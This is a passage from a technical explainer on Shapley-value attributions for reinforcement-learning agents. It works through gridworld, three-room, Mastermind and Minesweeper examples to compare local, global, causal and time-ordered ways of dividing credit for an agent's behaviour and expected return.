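A third kind of averaging uses knowledge of what causes what. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, average over the values the hidden features would take if we set the visible ones in the world. A feature then gets credit both for its direct effect on the output and for its indirect effect through other features. The intervention of Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, changes only the program's inputs.

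*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared causal and marginal averaging on a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The state has eight features, including three joint angles, the horizontal and vertical distances from the arm's tip to the lever, and the lever's angle. The joint angles largely determine the two distances. Remman and colleagues explained the arm's actions at three moments: when it was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

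Causal averaging generally gave more credit to the joint angles and marginal averaging gave more to the distances, even though the policy was the same. Under marginal averaging, the distances received more than half of the total credit for three of the four actions during the pull. Remman and colleagues find the causal result more intuitive because the actions control the joints directly.

During the grasp, however, causal averaging gave the lever's angle the smallest share overall, though the arm surely needs that information to grasp the lever. The researchers suspect that the method gave some of the angle's credit to features earlier in the assumed causal order. That order was also partly wrong, because the software forced them to treat the joint angles as causes of the gripper's position. With three moments and no known correct answer, the study shows that the choice of averaging matters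 for a real robot, but it doesn't show which choice is best.

### The agent produces its own reference data

An agent's policy determines which states it visits, and therefore which states the average includes, whereas the data in the census example stay the same whatever the model predicts. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with Gridworld-B, a five-state grid where the best action is east in state 1 and north everywhere else. States 1 and 5 have the same x coordinate, but an optimal agent never enters state 5, so seeing x is enough for the masked agent in state 1 to go east. If the agent sometimes passed through state 5, then in state 1, seeing only x, it would sometimes go east and sometimes north.

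For the same reason, the explanation of a choice can change while the choice stays the same. Suppose an agent in the three rooms has learned to follow the arrow in room one but still tosses a coin in the other two. It spends 40% of its time in room one, 40% in room two and 20% in room three. If it sees a left arrow but not the room number, it goes left with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. In room one, the arrow contributes 0.35 to the choice of the left door, and the room number contributes 0.15.

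| The agent follows the arrow in | Probability of going left, seeing only a left arrow | Share of arrow in room one | Share of room number in room one |
|---|---|---|---|
| room one | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| rooms one and two | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| all three rooms | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent behaves the same way in room one at all three stages. The room number loses its credit because the agent learns to do the same thing elsewhere.

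Explanations computed during training therefore go out of date, as Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. A related problem is that data collected by an earlier version of the agent, or by a different agent, contain the wrong mix of states, and the average has to correct for this.

A masked agent may also reach states that the original agent never visits. A vehicle that can't see the first sign turns left half the time, and the left-hand road leads to junctions that it never normally meets. If it can see the signs there, it follows its original policy, which may have had little or no training on those junctions. If we hide the distance there as well, conditional averaging uses the familiar junctions with the same arrow. When the arrow points straight ahead, there are no such junctions to average over, so the formula gives no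 answer. A neural network trained to represent the masked policy would produce an answer, but not necessarily a meaningful one. Beechey and Şimşek prove that such a network can recover the exact probabilities only for states that the original policy visits.

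## How is expected return divided among the features of one state?

To explain the return, we have to choose a masked policy and decide where the agent follows it. Beechey and colleagues use it in one state at a time. For the state $s$ that they want to explain, the payoff of a coalition $K$ is

$$w(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,], \qquad \mu(a \mid s') = \begin{cases} \pi_K(a \mid s) & \text{if } s' = s \\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

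The agent starts in $s$. Each time it is in $s$, it sees only the features in $K$ and chooses an action from the masked policy. In every other state it sees all the features and follows its usual policy. The payoff of $K$ is the average return over many such runs. The Shapley values of this game, called the outcome game, are the features' shares of the return.

This definition isolates the influence of the information available in $s$. The environment and the agent's behaviour in other states are the same for every coalition, so any difference in return must come from what the agent does in $s$. The difference may take a long time to appear, because the action in $s$ affects which states the agent reaches afterwards, and the payoff includes all the later rewards. If we also hid the features in those later states, we couldn't tell which decisions had changed the return. Hiding features in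 every state therefore defines a different game, which the next section covers.

The features' Shapley values add up to $v^\pi(s) - w(\emptyset)$, which is usually less than the whole expected return, $v^\pi(s)$. The remainder, $w(\emptyset)$, is the expected return if the agent sees none of the features of $s$ but all the features of every later state.

### Two junctions and a room

At the second junction in the road-sign example, the sign reads (left, 2 miles). Turning left takes the vehicle to its destination, for a return of 9. Turning right takes it off the map and ends the episode with a return of −1, so a vehicle that turned at random would average 4. Beechey and colleagues calculate each feature's share of the expected return for both imagined agents. Agent A uses only the arrow, while Agent B can find the way from either the arrow or the distance.

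| Return from the second junction | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance visible | 9 | 9 |
| Only direction visible | 9 | 9 |
| Only distance visible | 4 | 9 |
| Neither visible | 4 | 4 |
| **Share of direction** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Share of distance** | 0 | 2.5 |

Both agents gain 5 from the sign, but their gains are divided differently among the features. So the choice of masked policy matters as much for the return as it did for behaviour.

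At the first junction, both features have a share of 0 for either agent, because the two roads are equally short and the vehicle is assumed to drive well on the left-hand road, which it never takes. Suppose instead that it had learned nothing about that road and drove off the map at the next junction. Turning left would then give a return of −2, and turning at random would give an average of 3. The sign at the first junction would be worth 5, or 2.5 for each feature under conditional averaging. An outcome share can therefore depend on how the agent behaves in places it never normally goes.

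In room one of three, hiding the arrow halves the return to 0.405, whether or not the room number is visible. The arrow's share is therefore 0.405 and the room number's is 0, whereas the arrow's share in the prediction explanation was 0.

### From action probabilities to return

In these examples, the agent can't return to the state being explained. After its first action it follows its usual policy to the end, so each action has its ordinary action value whichever features were visible:

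$$w(K) = \sum_a \pi_K(a \mid s)\, q^\pi(s,a)$$

Only the probabilities depend on $K$. The outcome game is therefore a weighted sum of behaviour games, one for each action, and the weights are the action values. Since Shapley values are linear, the shares combine in the same way. If $\phi_i^{a}$ is feature $i$'s share in the probability of action $a$, its share in the return is

$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \sum_a q^\pi(s,a)\, \phi_i^{a}$$

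We can check this against the tables. At the second junction, the direction raises Agent A's probability of turning left by 0.5 and lowers its probability of turning right by 0.5, so the direction's outcome share is 9 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 5. For Agent B, the behaviour shares are half as large, which gives 2.5 for each feature. At the first junction, both turns are worth 8, so the outcome share is 8 × 0.25 − 8 × 0.25 = 0. In room one, the arrow's share is 0.81 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.405.

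A feature's behaviour shares add up to zero over the actions, because the action probabilities add up to 1 for every coalition. Its outcome share therefore depends only on the differences between action values. When there are two actions, the outcome share is the behaviour share times the difference in value. Outcome shares thus distinguish the three rooms, which the behaviour explanation could not do. The arrow's behaviour share is the same in every room, but its outcome share rises from 0.405 in room one to 0.45 in room two and 0.5 in room three, as choosing the wrong door loses more expected return.

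Time enters through the action values, which include every later reward. Linearity also lets us split a share by when the rewards arrive. If $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is feature $i$'s share in the expected reward $R_{t+k+1}$, then

$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \phi_i^{(0)} + \gamma\, \phi_i^{(1)} + \gamma^2 \phi_i^{(2)} + \dots$$

In room one, the arrow contributes nothing to the first two rewards, which are always 0. It raises the expected third reward from 0.5 to 1, and multiplying that gain of 0.5 by the discount of 0.81 gives 0.405 again.

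The formula also makes the difference from a prediction explanation precise. Suppose the value estimate is exact and the masked policy uses conditional averaging. The two payoffs are then

$$w_{\text{prediction}}(K) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_K) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\, q^\pi(s',a)$$

$$w_{\text{outcome}}(K) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_K) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\, q^\pi(s,a)$$

The prediction and outcome explanations both average over the states $s'$ that match the visible features, using the actions the agent would take in each. The prediction explanation uses the value of those actions in $s'$, while the outcome explanation uses their value in $s$, where the agent actually is. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, average the value of a given action over all the matching observations. They call the result an explanation of expected return, but it is a prediction explanation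 in the sense used here.

When some actions are impossible in $s$, how much the masked policy is rescaled depends on which features are visible. The formula still holds if we compute the behaviour shares from the rescaled probabilities, but not if we use the original ones.

### When the agent goes wrong later

The formula uses the action values of the agent's own policy, including any mistakes that policy makes. Suppose a faulty agent follows the arrow in rooms one and two but takes the opposite door in room three. It never gets out, so its return is always 0.

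In room one, both doors now have an action value of 0, because the agent fails in room three even if it gets that far. So the arrow's outcome share in room one is 0, even though the agent reads the arrow and needs it to reach room two. A useful feature can therefore have a share of 0 because the agent fails later. Fixing the fault in room three would raise the arrow's share in room one to 0.405.

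In room three, the shares do reveal the fault. Suppose the arrow points left.

| Visible in room three | Probability of going left | Return |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| room number | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| arrow | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| room number and arrow | 0 | 0 |

If the agent sees only the arrow, it behaves as it does on average under a left arrow, going left in two of the three rooms. When it also sees the room number, it mistakenly goes right. The room number therefore has the larger negative share, −0.33, compared with −0.17 for the arrow. The total, −0.5, is negative because the agent would do better by guessing.

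### States that the agent can revisit

Many agents can return to a state they have already visited, as when a robot bumps into a wall and stays where it is. The masked agent then chooses again with the same features missing. Let $p_a$ be the masked probability of action $a$ in $s$. Let $c_a$ be the expected discounted reward the agent collects after action $a$ until it returns to $s$ or the episode ends. Let $d_a$ be the expected discount on return, which is the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps the return takes and $\gamma^T$ counts as 0 if the agent never returns.

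Once the agent is back in $s$, its prospects are the same as at the start, so

$$w(K) = \sum_a p_a \bigl(c_a + d_a\, w(K)\bigr)$$

Solving for $w(K)$ gives

$$w(K) = \frac{\sum_a p_a c_a}{1 - \sum_a p_a d_a}$$

Between visits the agent follows its usual policy, so $c_a$ and $d_a$ are the same for every coalition. If the agent can't return, every $d_a$ is 0, $c_a$ is the ordinary action value, and the first formula applies. If it can return, the probabilities also appear in the denominator and the outcome shares are no longer a weighted sum of behaviour shares, so we have to calculate each coalition's payoff first and then take Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek's approximation method accounts for this by learning action values that depend on which features are visible. These action values are $c_a + d_a\,w(K)$ in the notation above.

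Gridworld-B shows how much repeated visits can matter. State 1 is at the bottom of the left column, below a gap that blocks the way north. State 2 is at the bottom of the right column, and above it are states 3 and 4 and then a goal. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A, and a blocked move leaves the agent where it is but still gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to go east from state 1 and north from everywhere else, which gives a return of 6 from state 1 and 7 from state 2.

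The agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of states 2, 3 and 4. If it sees nothing, it therefore goes east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. Beechey and colleagues report the following returns.

| Visible features | Probability of east in state 1 | Return from state 1 | Probability of east in state 2 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/7 | 0 | 1/7 | 6.83 |
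| x | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| y | 1/3 | 4 | 1/3 | 6.5 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

The formula for revisited states reproduces these numbers. In state 1, going north costs 1 and brings the agent straight back, so $c = -1$ and $d = 1$. Going east gives $c = 6$ and $d = 0$. With no features visible, the return is

$$w(\emptyset) = \frac{\frac{6}{7} \times (-1) + \frac{1}{7} \times 6}{1 - \frac{6}{7}} = 0$$

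The agent wastes six moves on average before it happens to go east. If it sees y, it wastes only two, and its return is 4. The share of x is 4 and the share of y is 2.

In state 2, where the wrong move is east, into the edge of the grid, x has a share of 0.33 and y a share of −0.17. An agent that sees only y knows it is in the bottom row, where it goes east a third of the time, compared with a seventh of the time over the whole grid, so seeing y makes the wrong move more likely. When x is also visible, y does no harm, but its average contribution is still negative. The agent's policy is optimal, so a negative share doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has a fault. In states 3 and 4, where either coordinate is enough to identify the right move, each has a share of only 0.08.

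Using the first formula in state 1 would give very different shares, 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y. Under the usual policy, going north is worth 5 and going east is worth 6, because the agent would waste one move and then go the right way. These shares are correct for a different question, in which the agent lacks the features only on its first visit to the state. The ratio between the shares changes from 2:1 to 8:1, so the two formulas' results differ by more than scale.

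The better version depends on the situation we want to model. Hiding the features on every visit represents a sensor that always fails in one place. But the masked agent has no memory, so it keeps walking into the wall, whereas a person in the dark would soon try another direction. Large shares in a state that the agent can revisit may partly reflect this repeated failure.

Without discounting, the masked agent could get stuck forever. If we replaced the hidden features with fixed values and the policy then always chose north in state 1, the denominator would be zero and the return would fall without limit. Averaging the agent's own choices prevents this in any state that the agent normally visits and leaves, because the average always includes that state, so the masked agent keeps some probability of taking an action that leads away from it.

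### Mixing two policies

The linearity axiom is easy to misread when the payoff is a return, because it mixes policies differently for returns than for behaviour. For returns, Beechey and colleagues state that a feature's contribution to a weighted sum of two policies' expected returns is the same weighted sum of its contributions under each policy. For behaviour, they state the axiom for a composite policy that chooses between two policies afresh at every step.

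One agent follows the arrow in every room, and another always takes the opposite door. If we toss a coin at the entrance to choose which agent makes every decision, the expected return is half of 0.81 plus half of 0, or 0.405. If we toss a coin in every room instead, the chance of getting out is 1/8 and the expected return is about 0.10. The expected return is the average of the two agents' returns only when we choose one agent for the whole episode, because success depends on making several right decisions in a row.

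The same is true of the shares. In room one, the arrow's outcome share is 0.405 for the first agent. It is 0 for the second, because that agent fails in room two even if it guesses the first door correctly. When one toss picks the agent for the whole episode, the arrow's share is the average of the two, about 0.20. With a new toss at every door, the combined agent goes left half the time whatever the arrow shows, so the arrow's share is 0. Averaging the explanations of two agents therefore doesn't explain a system that switches between them during an episode.

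Mixing policies at every step averages their action probabilities in each state, but it can also change how often the agent is in each state. Conditional averaging uses those frequencies, so the composite policy's behaviour shares may also differ from the weighted sum.

### One game of Mastermind

Beechey and colleagues follow their Mastermind agent through a complete episode. An episode lasts up to three guesses, and the correct guess gives a reward of 0. The code is AB, and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB. No board recurs and all four guesses are always allowed, so the first formula applies. The value of each guess, when the agent plays optimally afterwards, is easy to work out.

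| Before guess | What the agent can work out | Value of each guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | −1 for all four |
| 2 | the code is AB or BA | −0.5 for AB and BA, −1.5 for AA and BB |
| 3 | the code is AB | 0 for AB, −1 for the others |

On the empty board, the behaviour explanation gives large positive shares to the empty bottom row, where the first guess will go. The agent always opens with AA, and it can tell from the empty row that the game has just begun. The outcome explanation gives every feature a share of 0. The table shows that all four opening guesses are equally good, so no feature can affect the return by influencing which one the agent chooses.

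Before the second guess, the clue about AA has a large positive share in both the agent's choice (its behaviour share) and the agent's return (its outcome share). These shares measure slightly different things, because AB would be just as good as the agent's choice, BA, and either is worth 1 more than AA or BB. A feature's outcome share is therefore its share in the combined probability of guessing AB or BA. A feature that only made the agent prefer BA to AB would have a behaviour share but no outcome share.

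Before the last guess, only AB is correct, and it is worth 1 more than any other guess, so each feature's outcome share equals its share in the probability of guessing AB. The second guess and its clues have high shares in both explanations. They also have high shares in the prediction, since the agent is now certain to earn the highest possible return. The three explanations differed at first but became similar because the consequences of the choice changed during the game.

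### Minesweeper

Minesweeper is a harder test because it has about 175,000 states and the shares are difficult to guess by looking at the board. Beechey and colleagues trained their agent with Q-learning. The 16 squares are the features, so explaining one position requires evaluating 65,536 coalitions. They estimated the returns by playing out many games from the position.

Opening a mine gives a reward of −1 and ends the game, and every other move gives 0. Without discounting, the expected return is minus the probability that the agent eventually hits a mine. An outcome share is therefore the amount that seeing a square adds to the agent's chance of surviving the game. In the original version of the example, Beechey and colleagues set the penalty at −20. For the same policy, that penalty multiplies every outcome share by 20 and leaves the behaviour shares unchanged, so the size of an outcome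 share means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

The example covers two consecutive Minesweeper positions. In the first, the agent can use the visible numbers to locate one mine and narrow the other to two possible squares. The agent opens the square at (4, 2), and the number there shows where the second mine is. In the second position, the agent safely opens (4, 4). In both positions, the square at (4, 2) contributes most to the agent's choice and to its expected return.

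Beechey and colleagues attribute this to the number at (4, 2). Their explanation is convincing for the second position, but in the first the agent can see only that the square is still closed, not what its number is. The square's share must therefore come from how that fact affects the agent's choice of move. Seeing that the square is closed makes the agent more likely to open it, which is the best move available.

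The number matters in the first position through the action value. Opening (4, 2) is valuable partly because the agent will see the number on its next turn and can use it to avoid the second mine. The outcome game includes this benefit because the agent sees the whole board again as soon as it leaves the position. A feature can therefore receive a large share by leading the agent to information it doesn't yet have.

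In the second position, the explanation also gives negative shares to the two closed squares that hide the mines. These shares are harder to interpret and need a separate check. The example shows that the shares can direct attention to the right square on a board with many plausible candidates. But it covers only two positions, and the explanation offered for the first was plausible but not right.

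## What changes when the same information matters at many time steps?

In the outcome game, the agent loses some features in one state and sees everything again as soon as it leaves that state. Many real losses of information last longer. A vehicle whose camera fails at one junction can't read the signs at later junctions either. To measure a feature's contribution over a whole episode, we need a game in which the agent can lose it at more than one step.

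Beechey and colleagues defined such a game in 2023. The agent starts in state $s$ and follows the masked policy in every state it meets:

$$w_{\text{global}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

They call the resulting shares global, and the shares from hiding features in one state local. Their example is a user who wants to know which parts of the road system to improve for self-driving vehicles. Seeing a pedestrian matters a lot in a few states, while road markings matter a little in many. A local explanation covers only one state.

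In the first of the three rooms, the arrow's local share is 0.405. If the agent can't see the arrow in any room, it has to guess three times and gets out in one of eight episodes on average, so its expected return is about 0.101. The arrow's global share is therefore 0.709, while the room number's share is still 0.

### Losses that overlap

The global share is less than three times the local one. Hiding a single arrow in any room halves the agent's chance of getting out, so it lowers the expected return from the start by 0.405.

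| Arrows hidden | Expected return from the start | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 0 |
| any one | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| any two | 0.203 | 0.608 |
| all three | 0.101 | 0.709 |

The three single losses add up to 1.215, which is more than the agent earns. They overlap because an agent that has already gone wrong in room one has no return left to lose in room two. To divide the actual loss of 0.709, we can treat the three arrows as the players. An arrow adds 0.101 if it joins first, 0.203 if it joins second and 0.405 if it joins last, so each has a Shapley value of 0.236.

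The drop in expected return from hiding information at a single time step can also understate how much that information matters. Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task and earns 1 if either succeeds, with no discounting. Each attempt has its own sign, and it always succeeds if the agent can see the sign and succeeds half the time if it can't. Hiding one sign doesn't change the expected return, because the other attempt is certain to succeed. Hiding both leaves a 1/4 chance of failing twice, which lowers the expected return by 0.25. Whichever sign is revealed first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each sign a Shapley value of 0.125.

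A single-state explanation misses these interactions because it tests each piece of information with all the others in place. A developer who tested the two signs one at a time would conclude that the agent needs neither. In a chain of 20 rooms without discounting, the same procedure would give individual losses that add up to 10, although the agent's return is 1. The losses add up correctly only when the decisions don't interact, for example if every door led to the next room and each correct door gave its own reward.

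### Discounting and the chance of getting there

We can work out exactly how much a local share is worth at the start of an episode. Let $T$ be the number of steps before the agent first reaches state $s$, and count $\gamma^T$ as 0 if it never does. Hiding features in $s$ alone changes nothing before that moment, and from then on the agent's expected return is the payoff of the local game. Measured from the start, feature $i$'s share is therefore

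$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\,\phi_i^{\text{outcome}}(s)$$

The factor multiplies the discount by the chance of reaching the state. If the agent reaches a state in one episode out of five, always after 20 steps, a discount of 0.9 per step gives a factor of about 0.024. A local share of 5 in that state then adds about 0.12 to the expected return from the start.

However, a later decision can count as much as an earlier one. The arrow's local share is 0.5 in room three, and two steps of discounting reduce it to 0.405, the same as in room one. All three doors lead to the same reward at the same time, so they are equally important when measured from the start. A later decision loses weight when the rewards that depend on it also come later.

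Hiding information at one step can change the factor for a later step, which explains both examples above. If the agent has to guess at the first two doors, it reaches room three a quarter of the time, and the arrow there is worth 0.101 instead of 0.405. With two attempts, an agent that sees the first sign never needs the second attempt, so the second sign is worth nothing at the start. If it can't see the first sign, it needs the second attempt half the time, and the second sign is worth 0.25.

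### A player for every feature at every step

For the most detailed account, we can treat each feature at each time step as a separate player. A coalition then specifies which features the agent sees at each step. The agent follows the masked policy for the features visible at that step, and the payoff is the expected return from the start.

The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of time steps. The 16 squares of the small Minesweeper board form $2^{16}$ coalitions. If each square at each step were a separate player, 20 steps would give 320 players and $2^{320}$ coalitions, about $2 \times 10^{96}$. The number of players may even be infinite because, as Beechey and Şimşek note, a return can accumulate over infinitely many decisions.

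Researchers who explain forecasts already use players of this kind. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) explain models that predict the next 24 values of a series from the last 24. One of their datasets has 14 hourly weather features, so 24 hours of input give 336 players. The payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast, so a positive share means seeing a feature at a particular hour made the forecast more accurate.

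Zhao and colleagues point out that the sum of a feature's shares over time does not generally equal its share in the game that hides it at every step. Suppose, for example, that an agent must enter a long random code at each of two doors and earns 1 for passing both. A sign at each door shows the code, and a screen at the second door shows it too. An agent that can't see a code has practically no chance of guessing it.

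| Player | Share when hidden throughout | Share at door one | Share at door two | Sum over doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Screen | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If the agent never sees the sign, it can't pass the first door, so the screen is useless. In the more detailed game, the agent can also see the sign at the first door but lose it at the second, and then the screen lets it succeed. An engineer worried about permanent failures should use the shares in the first column, while one worried about brief interruptions needs the more detailed game.

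The forecasting experiments also support the argument about overlap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the inputs by importance, replaced them with their averages in that order, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. Scores from testing one input at a time were too low for inputs that could replace each other. Rankings based on Shapley values did better across several datasets and types of model. However, the Shapley values and the test both used averages in place of hidden inputs, so the result might not hold for other ways of hiding them.

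Filling in averages can also add sudden jumps to a series that changes slowly. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of how long patients will survive, instead draws each hidden value from a distribution that depends on the patient's features at the previous time step. This makes the filled-in values more realistic, but they can then contain part of the information that was meant to be hidden. If a sign stays in view for several steps, hiding it at one step has almost no effect when the previous step reveals what it showed.

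Treating every feature at every time step as a separate player isn't always desirable, even when it is feasible. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) argues that this scatters the credit for a joint pattern over many small shares, so it uses groups of related variables over stretches of time as the players instead. For an agent, a natural group might be all the features it reads from one sensor during one stage of a task.

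An agent's later observations depend on its earlier actions, whereas the inputs to a forecast are fixed. The player "arrow in room two" therefore has to be the agent's ability to see whatever arrow is in that room, if it gets there, rather than a particular arrow pointing left.

### Past inputs behind one prediction

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early method for explaining sequences, also works on a fixed record. The paper explains a recurrent neural network that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. The network reads events one by one and carries a summary of the past forward as its hidden state. Ordinary SHAP changes only the latest event and leaves the hidden state alone, so it gives that event all the credit.

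TimeSHAP replaces values anywhere in the sequence with their averages. The players can be features (each replaced in every event), events (each with all its features replaced), or cells (one feature in one event). On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. The change was followed by a login and a transaction, a sequence that fraud analysts recognise as typical of account takeover.

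The median sequence had about 139 events, too many for an exact calculation. Bento and colleagues therefore combine old events into a single player. Working backwards from the latest event, they split the sequence into an older and a newer part and calculate each part's Shapley value. They stop when the older part's share falls below a chosen threshold. With their threshold, the median number of players fell to 14.

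This works well if older events matter little, as they usually did in the fraud data, but it is risky to assume that in general. Zhao and colleagues found that recent inputs did not consistently matter more across types of forecasting model. A block of old events can also have a small total share because large positive and negative effects inside it cancel out.

TimeSHAP could explain a single action of an agent with memory by dividing the action's probability among the agent's past observations. It couldn't explain the agent's return this way, because it works on one prediction at a time from a recorded sequence.

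### Letting earlier steps join first

Ordinary Shapley values include orders in which the arrow in room three joins before the arrow in room one. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow some orders to count more than others:

$$\phi_i^{(\omega)} = \sum_{\sigma} \omega(\sigma)\,\bigl(w(B_i^\sigma \cup \{i\}) - w(B_i^\sigma)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an order in which the players join, $B_i^\sigma$ is the set of players before $i$ in that order, and the weights $\omega(\sigma)$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. For a time series, Frye and colleagues put all the weight on chronological order.

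Any choice of weights satisfies efficiency, linearity and nullity, but unequal weights generally violate symmetry. The three arrows are interchangeable, and so are the two signs, but their shares depend heavily on the order.

| Player | All orders | Earliest first | Latest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow in room one | 0.236 | 0.101 | 0.405 |
| Arrow in room two | 0.236 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Arrow in room three | 0.236 | 0.405 | 0.101 |
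| Sign at attempt one | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sign at attempt two | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the earliest-first column, the share of the arrow in room one is its value to an agent that will have to guess at every later door. In the latest-first column, it is the arrow's value to an agent that will see every later arrow, which is the local share.

Frye and colleagues tested the time-ordered version on a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. The shares fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of 10 over the whole second. The researchers also trained a separate network on each initial stretch of the recording. These networks' accuracy closely matched the running total of the time-ordered shares, so the shares measure what each step adds to the steps before it.

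The early steps received the credit because they came first and the later steps mostly repeated their information. Nothing else set them apart, since a typical seizure lasts at least 30 seconds and each recording was an arbitrary slice from the middle of one, or from normal activity. The signs example follows the same pattern, but in the arrows example the last room gets the most credit. Putting earlier steps first moves credit towards the beginning when steps can replace each other, and towards the end when they depend on each other.

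A practical compromise is to keep the steps in order but average over all orders of the features within each step. This preserves symmetry between features seen at the same time. It also requires far fewer coalitions, because each one consists of everything from the earlier steps and any subset of the features from the current step. For 16 features and 20 steps, that makes 1,310,701 coalitions instead of $2^{320}$. The *shapr* package (2025) supports such partial orderings for ordinary prediction models. Beechey and colleagues suggest asymmetric values as an extension of SVERL but haven't developed this extension.

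In some games, players can join in only one order. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) divide the credit for a correct answer among the steps of a language model's reasoning. They argue that the symmetry axiom can't apply literally because later steps build on earlier ones. They prove that if only one order is allowed, each step's share is the value of the reasoning up to and including that step minus the value of the reasoning before it. They consider this a poor basis for credit because it requires an accurate value for every partial solution, and errors can carry over from one step to the next.

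An agent can easily miss the arrow in room two and see the one in room three, whereas it makes little sense to delete a step of an argument and keep the reply to it. The order in which players join a game doesn't have to match the order of events. For state features, then, putting earlier steps first is a choice about what to measure, and the ordinary average over all orders can still be used.

### Averaging over states

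A global share still depends on the starting state. To get a single number for each feature, Beechey and colleagues average the global shares over the steady-state distribution. They prefer this to averaging over the states where episodes begin, which would give those states too much weight in long tasks.

They report 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y in Gridworld-B. The shares in each state are easy to recalculate.

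| Starting state | Return seeing neither | Return seeing y | Return seeing x or both | Global shares of x and y | Local shares of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.33 and −0.17 |
| 3 | 7.67 | 8 | 8 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.08 and 0.08 |
| 4 | 8.83 | 9 | 9 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.08 |

With the steady-state weights of 1/7 for state 1 and 2/7 for each of the others, the averages are 0.86 for x and 0.36 for y. Swapping the weights of states 1 and 2 gives the published figures, so they are probably a mistake. The conclusion that x matters more than y holds either way.

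Seeing y does harm in state 2, so its local share there is negative. But seeing y also prevents mistakes in states 3 and 4, which a local explanation of state 2 misses. Over the whole route, the two effects cancel exactly.

The large shares in state 1 call for some caution because the masked policy is based on how often the original agent is in each state. An agent that sees neither coordinate keeps getting stuck in state 1 and spends half its time there, compared with 1/7 for the original agent, so the policy may suit it much less well. Hiding features everywhere makes this mismatch worse, since every mistake can lead to more unfamiliar situations.

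The average also counts some decisions more than once. In the three rooms, the arrow's global share is 0.709 from room one, 0.675 from room two and 0.5 from room three, for an average of 0.628. The arrow in room three contributes to all three numbers. The right figure for the loss over a whole episode is 0.709, the share from room one, where the episode starts.

Averaging local shares seems simpler, but for behaviour and prediction explanations the result is always zero. Beechey and colleagues prove this for averages over the steady-state distribution. For behaviour, the average payoff of any coalition $K$ is

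$$\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}[\,\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_K = s_K\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\pi(a \mid S)\,]$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $K$, so adding a feature to a coalition changes the payoff by zero on average, and the feature's average share is zero. The same argument works for predictions, with the value estimate in place of the action probability. In the three rooms, the room number's shares in the prediction are −0.093, −0.003 and 0.097, which add up to zero apart from rounding. The arrow's share in the choice of the left door is 0.5 when it points left and −0.5 when it points right.

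The efficiency axiom, to which Beechey and colleagues attribute the result, implies only that the sum of all features' Shapley values averages to zero. In their proof, each feature's Shapley value averages to zero because of conditional averaging. Marginal averaging also gives zero, but for a different reason. If we combine the visible features of one random state with the hidden features of another, it doesn't matter on average which state supplied which part. A coalition and its complement therefore have the same average payoff, so a feature's average contributions to coalitions cancel in pairs.

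To compare how much features matter overall, we need an average in which positive and negative shares don't cancel. Zhao and colleagues average the absolute values of the shares, but the results no longer add up to the payoff. To explain behaviour, we can instead average the shares in the action the agent takes. In the three rooms, this gives 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the room number.

Local outcome shares need not average to zero, because hiding features can lower the return in every state. The arrow's average is 0.452 in the three rooms, and the averages in Gridworld-B are 0.71 for x and 0.29 for y. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether such an average is useful. It is the average effect of hiding features in one state picked at random from the agent's experience, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding them in several states together. In the task with two attempts, the average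 is 0 because an agent that sees the signs never reaches its second attempt, but losing both signs lowers its return by 0.25.

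## How can the attributions be computed when exact calculation is too expensive?

An exact Shapley calculation needs the payoffs of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. In the behaviour and prediction games, each payoff is also an average over matching states, so the computation for one explanation grows with $2^n$ times the number of states. *BXRL* puts the practical limit at about 20 features, which form just over a million coalitions.

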